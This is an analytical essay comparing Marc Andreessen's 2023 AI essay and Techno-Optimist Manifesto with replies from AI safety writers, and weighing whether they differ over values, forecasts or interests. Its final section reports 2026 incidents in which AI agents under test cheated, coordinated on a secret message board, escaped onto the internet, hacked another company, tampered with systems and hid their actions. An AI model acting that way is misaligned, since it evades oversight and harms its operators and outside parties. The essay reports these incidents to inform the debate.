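# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the replies of AI safety writers: do they differ over values, facts or interests?

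## What Andreessen argued in his two essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned venture capitalist. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape and, in 2009, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. The technology industry reads his essays closely, and two that he published in 2023 started a long quarrel. *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 6) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 16) both dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Writers who take that fear seriously replied, and many of them said they shared most of his optimism. The two sides could differ over values (they want different things), facts (they expect different things from AI) or interests (money shapes what they say). Andreessen himself offered a version of each explanation.

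An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Safety writers are those who think advanced AI carries a serious existential risk, whatever they think of technology in general. They mostly fear that alignment work will fail or come too late. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an opposing movement that began online in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement for doing good by evidence and calculation, many of whose members worry about AI. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile.

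### The alarm of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They said they did not want to pause AI development in general. By May 5, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

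A shorter text followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had gone before a Senate subcommittee earlier that month to urge Congress to regulate AI.

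Andreessen published his first essay a week after the extinction statement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that outsiders had dismissed technology as trivial for much of his career but now called it evil, and that people in the industry had a responsibility to explain themselves. The immediate trigger was political. He told Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he could not let the resulting demands for regulation go on (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Fortune).

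### The June essay

Andreessen begins by defining AI as the use of mathematics and software to teach computers to "understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge" in ways similar to how people do it. He says it is a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He argues that smarter people do better in almost every domain, from health to conflict resolution, and that human intelligence has raised the standard of living roughly 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI adds to the stock of intelligence, so he reasons that it should improve whatever intelligence improves. He expects a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, doctor and political leader, along with faster growth, higher wages and new medicines. He even expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with better advice would make fewer mistakes. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation".

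Andreessen nearly agrees with the people he attacks about how much is at stake with AI. In the text on the a16z site, he writes that AI will very likely become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Andreessen explains the fear of AI as a moral panic, like earlier ones over electric light, cars and radio, though he concedes that a panic can grow up around a real problem. He sorts the advocates of regulation into Baptists and Bootleggers, an economist's label for two groups that back the same restriction, one from conviction and one for profit. In the 1920s, devout reformers supported Prohibition in the United States, and smugglers made fortunes from it. The Baptists of AI sincerely believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He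 suggests that some people are both, since anyone who draws a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger".

The more serious of the charge's two parts is about outcomes. Andreessen argues that bootleggers tend to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were too big to fail. The same banks are now much larger. He concludes that even if the Baptists are right about the danger, they will get the law that the incumbents want. This argument does not depend on any safety writer being dishonest. It also does not cover the interests on his own side. His firm, a16z, has invested in dozens of AI start-ups, as TIME noted in a profile of him.

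Andreessen grants that questioning motives is not enough, and turns to the arguments. His main objection to the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity is that it is "a profound category error". He argues that animals, including humans, fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to, whereas AI has no such history. It is math, code and computers, which people build, own, use and control. He concludes that AI has no wants or goals, so it cannot acquire the goal of killing anyone, and that it will not come to life any more than a toaster will. His argument depends on the step from "not alive" to "has no goals", which later experiments with AI systems have tested.

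He also objects to the safety writers' method. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the reply is usually that he can't prove it won't happen. He considers this too thin a basis for the measures people are calling for, which range from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. The mention of airstrikes refers to a proposal that spring by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety writer, that governments halt large training runs by international agreement and be willing to bomb a data center that violated it, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. The people who signed the pause letter had asked for a six-month pause, so Andreessen's complaint about violence doesn't apply to them, though his questions about falsification are fair to ask them too.

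He finds the position so extreme that he also questions the Baptists' motives, which he says he would not normally do. He accuses people who build AI and warn against it of boasting, and recalls John von Neumann's jibe at Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". He says professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He writes in the a16z text that "AI risk" has become a millenarian cult in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members await a catastrophe and a purified world after it. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI into it phrase by phrase.

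The comparison may describe how some people hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false, and it applies just as well to Andreessen's own side. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's October manifesto and called the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress".

Andreessen discusses four other risks more briefly. He regards campaigns against harmful speech and misinformation as a new form of censorship. (He calls the concern about such speech "AI alignment", the name that safety writers use for the problem of what an AI system will pursue.) He argues that AI will not cause mass unemployment, because the amount of work is not fixed. When goods become cheaper, he says, people have money to spend on other things, and other people find work making them. He also argues that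 AI will not cause crippling inequality, since the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone on the planet. He accepts the fourth risk, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He rejects a ban because he thinks anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and only a totalitarian state could stop its spread. He would instead enforce the existing laws against hacking, theft and bioweapons, and use AI for cyberdefense and biological defense.

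What frightens him most is that China will win "global AI dominance" and export its use of AI for authoritarian control. Andreessen ends with a plan in five points:

- Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but should not obtain rules that shield them from competition.
- Start-ups should have the same freedom, with no government help and no government-protected rivals.
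- Open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify, should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments should work with private firms to use AI against misuse, and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- The United States and its allies should use the combined power of companies, scientists and governments to make Western AI dominant, "including ultimately inside China itself".

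This is less libertarian than its reputation, since the last two points give the state a large role. It is also in tension with his case against a ban. If AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, it is hard to see how one bloc of countries could dominate it, and harder to see how releasing it freely would help them do so.

### The manifesto

By October Andreessen had widened his subject from AI to technology as a whole. The manifesto runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, much of it in single-sentence paragraphs. It is written like a creed, but it also makes an argument.

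Andreessen starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth." He writes that a society without growth turns to zero-sum thinking, then to internal fighting and collapse. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that technology is the only lasting source, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and the use of resources has sharp physical and political limits. He adds that technology may always have been the real cause of growth, since it made larger populations and heavier use of resources possible. As examples of what technology has solved, he says that the Green Revolution ended starvation, heating dealt with cold, and vaccines dealt with pandemics. He infers that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology created.

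Andreessen relies on markets to steer this invention. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that knowledge of what people need and what things cost is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices convey this knowledge, which a central planner never has. Markets also work with people as they are, since a baker need not be benevolent to supply bread. He argues that most of the gain goes to the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces. Technology and markets together make up what he calls, after the philosopher Nick Land, the "techno-capital machine". In his account, falling prices free up spending power, which creates demand, which pays for more invention. By accelerationism he means deliberately pushing this cycle along.

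The cycle runs on energy and intelligence. Andreessen expects AI to make intelligence abundant and calls it "a universal problem solver". He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Material abundance would in turn support 50 billion or more people on Earth, and others beyond it. As Jones (2023) observed in Fortune, Andreessen assumes that people will eventually settle other planets. Because AI could save lives, he argues that slowing it down causes deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

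The reasoning behind the phrase is stronger than its provocative wording suggests. People notice the victims of a new technology, but they seldom notice those who die because a technology was never developed, since nobody can point to the missing cure. A society that counts only visible harm will repeatedly be too cautious. Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The country did not build them, and so went without a vast supply of emissions-free energy. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. He calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

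If AI would prevent N deaths a year, a delay of t years would mean N × t more deaths. But the delay might also save lives, if safety researchers used the time to lower the probability of a catastrophe. If they lowered it by p, and the catastrophe would kill D people, the delay would lose lives on balance only when N × t is greater than p × D. If, for illustration, AI would save a million people a year and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability by more than 1 in 8,000. Andreessen leaves out p × D. That is justified if he was right in June that extinction by AI is a category error, because p is then zero, so his charge of murder depends on that earlier claim.

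### Enemies and patron saints

Andreessen begins "The Enemy", a section near the end of the manifesto, by saying "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He claims that a "demoralization campaign" against technology and against life has gone on for six decades under various names. He lists twelve of them, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. He says many of the ideas behind them derive from Communism. The other enemies he names include stagnation, central planning, monopolies, unaccountable experts and Nietzsche's Last Man, a figure too comfortable to want anything.

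Andreessen doesn't name any safety writer as an enemy. But he groups their central concept, existential risk, with de-growth (the program of shrinking the economy), even though a person can want rapid growth and also fear extinction.

His courtesy toward people also has limits. He writes that those "captured" by these ideas suffer from ressentiment, Nietzsche's word for the grievance of the powerless that hardens into a morality. He says it causes them to hold "mistaken values" and that techno-optimists must help them find their way out. In June he had accused safety writers of misunderstanding what AI is and had attacked their motives, calling them boasters, paid alarmists or members of a cult, but by October he was faulting their values.

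The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism", whose work Andreessen recommends instead of providing endnotes. Economists and free-market advocates form the largest group. The list also includes Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol, Richard Feynman and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Another name on it is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist manifesto a decade later. Andreessen paraphrases the Futurist manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

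The list begins with @BasedBeffJezos, a pseudonym that plays on the name of Amazon's founder. Forbes revealed two months later that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI company. Under the pseudonym, he had helped to start e/acc in a May 2022 newsletter that he wrote with three others, including @bayeslord, who is second on the list. Three social media handles come first and the other 53 names follow in alphabetical order by first name, so Verdon's place at the top is no special honor. Andreessen's inclusion of the founders of e/acc shows a debt to them, but he did not adopt all their ideas. Verdon is open to the idea that machines may one day succeed humans, while Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people are "the ultimate resource".

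## Whether the two sides want different things

Andreessen wrote that people captured by anti-technology ideas hold "mistaken values". In the Faster, Please! interview *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he says the problem lies with elites and describes the general public as "actually quite optimistic". Many people who fear AI are also optimists by that standard, and several of them answered the manifesto by agreeing with most of it.

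### How much of the manifesto its critics accept

The most literal comparison comes from Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, who treated the manifesto as a list of about 108 statements in his book *On the Edge* (2024) and agreed with 84 percent of them, or roughly 91. He thought the others were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerating AI when it might threaten humanity's existence. Silver takes that threat seriously. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, cited his estimate of the risk of AI doom as 2 to 20 percent.

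The count is decent evidence that the two men value the same things, but poor evidence that they would vote for the same law, because it weights every statement equally and only a few are about AI. A reader could agree with nine-tenths of the manifesto and still oppose Andreessen on the one policy in dispute.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies and often criticizes the industry, expressed a similar view. "I am a techno-optimist, too," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted four days after the manifesto appeared. He added that long-term optimism doesn't require ignoring the risks.

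Two of the thinkers Andreessen names as patron saints worried about human survival long before his manifesto. In June 1955, John von Neumann published an essay called "Can We Survive Technology?". A month later, Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto with Albert Einstein and other scientists, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Neither man was against technology. Russell wanted governments to renounce war. Von Neumann doubted that banning particular technologies would work, because their useful and harmful applications lie so close together, a view Andreessen would find easier to accept.

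### Buterin's exception for AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote the longest reply from this position. His essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, is about 10,000 words long. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to Andreessen. The researcher Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) quotes and discusses much of it.

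Buterin, like Andreessen, starts out uneasy about any argument for slowing down. He says the benefits of technology are so large that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". He also points to the harm pessimists have done: the idea that growth would exhaust the Earth's resources helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

Buterin then makes an exception for AI, which he sees as a new type of mind rather than just another technology. He says it could overtake human abilities and become "the new apex species on the planet". He thinks it might cause human extinction, and he doubts that people would stay in charge even if it didn't. A superintelligent machine would know more than the person giving it orders, so societies that let machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. The machines might also take control themselves.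 Buterin asks his readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks that with enough time to talk they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He concludes that it would be hard to avoid a future in which humans are pets.

Nielsen finds this plausible but incomplete. Chess programs play far better than any person and chess is very competitive, yet people still run the game and hold the world title. The example is weaker than it looks, because chess players can exclude programs from their tournaments without putting themselves at a disadvantage, while a company or an army that excluded AI might lose to one that used it.

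Andreessen also dislikes human idleness. He opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because it "would turn people into zoo animals". He says people were meant to be useful and proud, and he calls humanity "the apex predator". Buterin wants humanity to keep that position but doubts that it will.

Buterin derives defensive acceleration, or d/acc, from these premises. He says the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. He proposes speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers or concentrate power. For example, this would favor vaccines over methods for making viruses deadlier. Buterin argues that the balance between attack and defense also shapes politics. Switzerland is hard to invade and easy to trade with, and he thinks this helped it stay free. He says the case for d/acc would hold even if the fear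 of AI proved unfounded.

Buterin does disagree with Andreessen about how markets behave. He writes that "maximize profit" will not automatically lead people to the technologies they most need. Henry Farrell, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Progress is good*, accuses the manifesto of teaching that profits and progress point in exactly the same direction. A standard economic argument supports Buterin. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen makes this point, and also complains that Buterin never specifies what should change. Someone could accept all of these criticisms and still want the future Andreessen wants.

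Safety writers received the essay warmly, but with some reservations. When Oliver Habryka (2023) reposted it on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, he said that much of it resonated with him but that he had conflicting feelings.

### Machines as successors

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then at OpenAI, came closest to saying that the two sides' values differ. His essay "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century" (2023) opens with praise for techno-optimism, which he thinks was right for almost all of human history. He is as impatient with obstruction as Andreessen is. The first malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, and Ngo blames six of those years on precautions the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

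Ngo then describes harms that have grown along with technology. Wars became so destructive that he thinks only luck and individual heroism prevented a nuclear one. Factory farms now kill about as many animals each year as there have ever been humans. Researchers can engineer pathogens that might start a pandemic. Ngo grants that techno-optimists have partial answers to each problem, and says he would still be a techno-optimist if these were the main problems.

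Ngo changes his mind because of AI agents. He argues that free people tend to push the world toward what people value, which is why freedom and technology have worked so well together. If AI agents make many of the decisions, they will push it toward whatever they value. Ngo thinks those values will most likely be good, but researchers don't understand how an AI system's motivations develop, and humanity has no "reset button" if it loses control. He wants people to put far more scientific effort into understanding minds, institutions and their own values, so that they can steer where the world goes. He calls this techno-humanism, a term he takes from the historian Yuval Harari.

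All of that is a disagreement about what AI will become. Ngo's objection about values concerns Nick Land, the philosopher from whom Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine". Land expects people to lose control of this process and welcomes that loss. Ngo quotes Land's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future" and calls his philosophy anti-humanist.

The founders of e/acc also imagine a future beyond humanity, though more cheerfully. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), Guillaume Verdon and @bayeslord start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They build on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it, and that life may have begun this way. They extend this idea to intelligence, markets and civilization, which they treat as ever better ways to find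 and use energy. They infer that the universe favors futures with larger and smarter civilizations, and they advise people to go along with it. Nothing in this account requires life to be biological. They write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Verdon measured progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they command.

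The physics can't justify Verdon's ethics, because the fact that a forest fire dissipates energy very quickly is no reason to start more of them. By his standard, a civilization of machines that used more energy than a human one would rank higher, whether or not any people survived. Most safety writers would reject that, so they and Verdon do differ over values.

Nothing in the manifesto suggests that Andreessen shares Verdon's standard. He does want people to use vastly more energy, but so that they can live better and there can be more of them. He writes that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

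Andreessen does not share the goals of everyone he cites. The people he lists as "patron saints" could not all agree with one another. Bertrand Russell, for example, was a socialist, and the manifesto names socialism as an enemy. Andreessen also uses Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for a cycle of invention and demand, but rejects Land's account of where it leads.

Andreessen rejects Land's vision of the future without arguing against it. "All the machines work for us" is a prediction, though it sounds like a statement of values, and Land predicts the opposite for the same machine. If people follow Andreessen's program and his prediction is wrong, they will get something like Land's future without having wanted it. Andreessen doesn't say how anyone would notice, or what they should do then.

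The text does show a smaller difference in values. Andreessen calls it "undoubtedly true" that technology takes some choices away from people as machines decide things for them, but he thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. Buterin and Ngo would want to know how many decisions would pass to machines and whether people could take them back.

### Risk and control

Andreessen lists aggression and relentlessness among his virtues, and he believes "in risk, in leaps into the unknown". Safety writers rarely talk like this. The two sides plainly differ in temperament, but how much of their disagreement this explains depends on what kind of risk they have in mind.

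A venture capitalist can lose only what he invests in each company, and one great success pays for many failures, so it makes sense for him to back long shots. Silver, a former professional poker player, told 80,000 Hours that the rational approach is to maximize expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. He argues that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, though it looked bold, was very unlikely to ruin Musk.

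Silver's example of the opposite attitude is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would press a button with a 50 percent chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making it slightly more than twice as good, and would keep pressing it. Each press raises the expected value, but after ten presses the world has one chance in 1,024 of still existing. Bankman-Fried was also a major funder of effective altruism, so accelerationists are not the only people willing to make ruinous bets.

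The manifesto doesn't endorse bets like that. Andreessen says he believes in taking people as they are, testing ideas empirically and making changes at the margin. By those standards, a step that might kill everyone would be a bad one, since nobody could learn from the failure. He can consistently praise leaps into the unknown because he doesn't think AI is one that might kill everyone.

The two sides are closer on centralized control than either usually admits. Andreessen's enemies include central planning and unelected experts who play God with other people's lives. Ngo also complains of a "creeping march of centralization". Buterin objects to plans for saving the world that rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", but he also thinks AI could produce such a group. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, and robot armies and automated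 surveillance would remove that need. Buterin notes that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let 500 people, or a five-person board, control a country.

Safety writers disagree more sharply with one another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Andreessen dreads the kind of authority that could enforce such a ban, and Buterin would have reason to dread it too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that danger because they are almost certain that everyone will die without the ban.

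### What a year of delay costs

People who want to slow AI may care about lives as much as Andreessen does, although he calls slowing it "a form of murder." Suppose, as an illustration not taken from any writer in the dispute, that a delay is justified only if it saves at least as many lives as it loses. It must then lower the risk of extinction by at least the number of lives lost in waiting, divided by the number of people alive. This suggests that people who value lives equally can still disagree about a delay because they estimate these numbers differently.

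If AI would save 10 million lives a year and 8.2 billion people are alive, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as it loses. If AI could prevent all of the about 62 million deaths each year, which is the most it could save, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now and assumes that the delay creates no new danger, such as a less careful developer taking the lead. Under those assumptions, someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent should want the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is zero, as Andreessen does, should oppose it. The two can care equally about every living person and disagree only because their forecasts differ.

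Counting future people strengthens the case for delay, and Andreessen clearly values them. If the lives at stake included all 50 billion people he hopes to see on Earth, the larger threshold would fall from 0.76 points to 0.12.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to worry about AI, makes a much fuller calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He also considers only people who already exist. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day.

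His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. The launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone at once is below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life instead of curing aging, the limit would be about 33 percent.

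Few people propose never building advanced AI, so the more useful models include the option of waiting while researchers make it safer. Bostrom finds that launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, and that a higher risk justifies waiting, typically for a single-digit number of years. The best wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He also expects researchers to learn the most once they have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios they should build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

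These models may overstate the harm of short delays. They use the same yearly chance of dying for everyone, 1 in 40, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 1 in 130, so the loss of life in the first years of a delay would be roughly a third of the loss in the models.

Critics have also attacked the values in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At the 97 percent limit, its formula treats a gamble with everyone's life the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would agree to that plan. Living people also want things besides more years for themselves, such as a future for their children and for humanity. Bostrom has replied that he wouldn't defend this moral view as correct, only as worth working out. In a note posted with the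 paper, he says that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors.

Bostrom can recommend waiting a few months or a very long time, depending on whose lives he counts. In 2003 he counted future generations and concluded that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The two positions conflict over values, but that conflict doesn't separate Andreessen from the safety writers. He hopes for billions of people on Earth and others in space, so he ought to prefer the longer wait if he believed in the danger.

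People who fear AI can also object to accelerating it without appealing to future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He gives his age as 58 and says the race to superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65.

### Whether both sides share a mistake

Some outsiders think the two camps are too alike for either to be right. Bill Benzon argues this in *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023), a post on his blog New Savanna. He describes both camps as insular and obsessed with technology and intelligence, and compares them to a television hero and his evil twin. He quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who accuses Andreessen of a "techno-optimist's fallacy", which is to reason that because technology has been good for people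 overall, each new technology must be good. Yglesias suspects that the manifesto is meant to turn a general fondness for progress into support for a rush to superintelligence.

Benzon took his idea partly from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to solve any problem would never question whether its goal was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations already behave like this. He thinks billionaires imagine an AI that stops at nothing because they act that way themselves. In his view, the fear of AI is probably sincere but reflects "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue".

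This fits some billionaires better than it fits Buterin, whose essay is about which technologies to hold back and which to push. It also has the same flaw as Andreessen's remark about a millenarian cult, since a system might pursue a goal without reflection for reasons unrelated to its makers' characters.

Benzon is right that the two sides share a premise. Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver", and safety writers fear it largely because they agree. If it turned out that intelligence could solve far fewer kinds of problems, AI would be unlikely to cure most diseases or overpower anyone.

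## Whether the two sides expect different things from AI

Andreessen and the safety writers both expect AI to become extremely powerful. They disagree about whether people will stay in control of it, whether the history of technology is a good guide to it, and what China would do if the United States slowed down.

### Goals without life

Andreessen's case is stronger than his line about the toaster suggests. Evolution made animals want to survive, and nobody has put a language model through anything similar. Its makers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, so there is no obvious reason for it to fear death or want territory. In 2023 most AI systems did nothing until somebody typed a request. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen granted that AI might be the most powerful technology ever invented, but called it just a "technical development" that responds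 to prompts.

Andreessen's argument fails at the step from "not alive" to "has no goals". A heat-seeking missile isn't alive, yet it chases aircraft. In the sense that matters here, a system has a goal if it chooses actions that bring about some result and changes them when circumstances change. Such a system can be dangerous without a survival instinct. It can't finish a long task if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown can be useful for reasons unrelated to evolution. Programmers also train modern AI systems by an automatic process that adjusts the system many times and keeps the changes that improve its score, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Training is therefore a kind of selection, as evolution is, and it can favor behavior that nobody intended.

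Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen on his podcast earlier in 2023, answered the June essay in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He agrees with Andreessen that people exaggerate the danger from misinformation and inequality, that regulation often does more harm than good, and that it would be very bad if China overtook the United States. He also expects abundance if researchers solve alignment, but he complains that Andreessen never engages with the possibility that they won't.

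Patel argues that harm can happen without anyone or anything intending it, so showing that AI has no wants doesn't show that it is safe. He gives two examples: the engineers who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want a meltdown, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want a leak from their lab to start a pandemic. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused Covid-19, but his argument doesn't depend on that example.

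In his June essay, Andreessen promises that AI will help with everything from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. Patel points out that this describes something "potentially more powerful than any human", and that a power great enough to save the world could also damage it. One reader objected that Andreessen promises to augment human intelligence, which is different from building a superhuman machine. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it assumes that the people whose intelligence AI augments will remain in charge, which is what the two sides dispute.

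In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out a related inconsistency. Andreessen describes an AI tutor as "infinitely compassionate" and, some pages later, insists that AI is only code and wants nothing. He could reply that "compassionate" describes only how the tutor behaves. But by the same reasoning, a system could behave deceitfully or aggressively without any feelings, and people would still have to deal with the behavior.

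Andreessen also debated the neuroscientist Sam Harris in 2023, in an episode of Harris's podcast *Making Sense* called "Debating the Future of AI". Harris had set out his view in a 2016 talk, starting from three premises: intelligence is information processing in a physical system, people will keep improving their machines, and human intelligence is far from the highest possible. He concluded that people will eventually build something much more intelligent than themselves, and compared their position to that of ants, which people don't hate but destroy without a second thought when they want to put up a building.

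Andreessen's point about evolution is a good reply to the fear that machines will hate people, but a poor one to Harris's fear that they will be indifferent. Harris's premises also have a gap, because they concern how capable machines will become and leave open whether the machines' goals will conflict with human ones.

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis has lasted better than his comparison of AI to a toaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated the demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* after critics told them that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world. They complain that the safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer. A commenter replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence.

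Both sides have a point. Nobody can safely test the claim that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, but people can test smaller claims on which the fear depends, such as whether AI systems will pursue a goal by means their makers have forbidden, whether they will hide it, and whether the makers will notice. If systems had become much more capable without ever using forbidden means or hiding what they did, the case for the fear would now look weaker.

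### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI models. The models began cheating together, according to the company's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They set up a secret message board inside OpenAI's systems, exchanged notes on it throughout May and June, and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff spotted the escape and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the models broke out again, and nobody noticed. OpenAI shut them down only in July, after they had broken into another AI company's network.

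That company was Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. OpenAI published more details in late August, which Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) summarizes. Some agents had tampered with OpenAI's own systems and tried to hide what they were doing, and others had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a milder case, in which agents left messages for one another on the comment boards of outside websites. This was closer to spam than hacking, but their test instructions forbade it.

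In September, OpenAI began to publish such cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

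These cases count heavily against the claim that AI is safe because people build, own and control it. The agents were not alive, but they acted against instructions and found another way out after staff had closed the first. Andreessen could reply that the agents were only pursuing a test score that people had set as their goal. That may well be true, but it supports Patel's argument that AI can do harm without wanting to. The cases are also relevant to Andreessen's question about how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, because OpenAI's staff took weeks or months to notice what its systems had done.

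The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, so their ability to break into networks was no surprise. Once staff understood what was happening, they shut the agents down. Nothing in the published accounts resembles a plan against humanity, and defeating organized human resistance would take far greater abilities than these agents showed.

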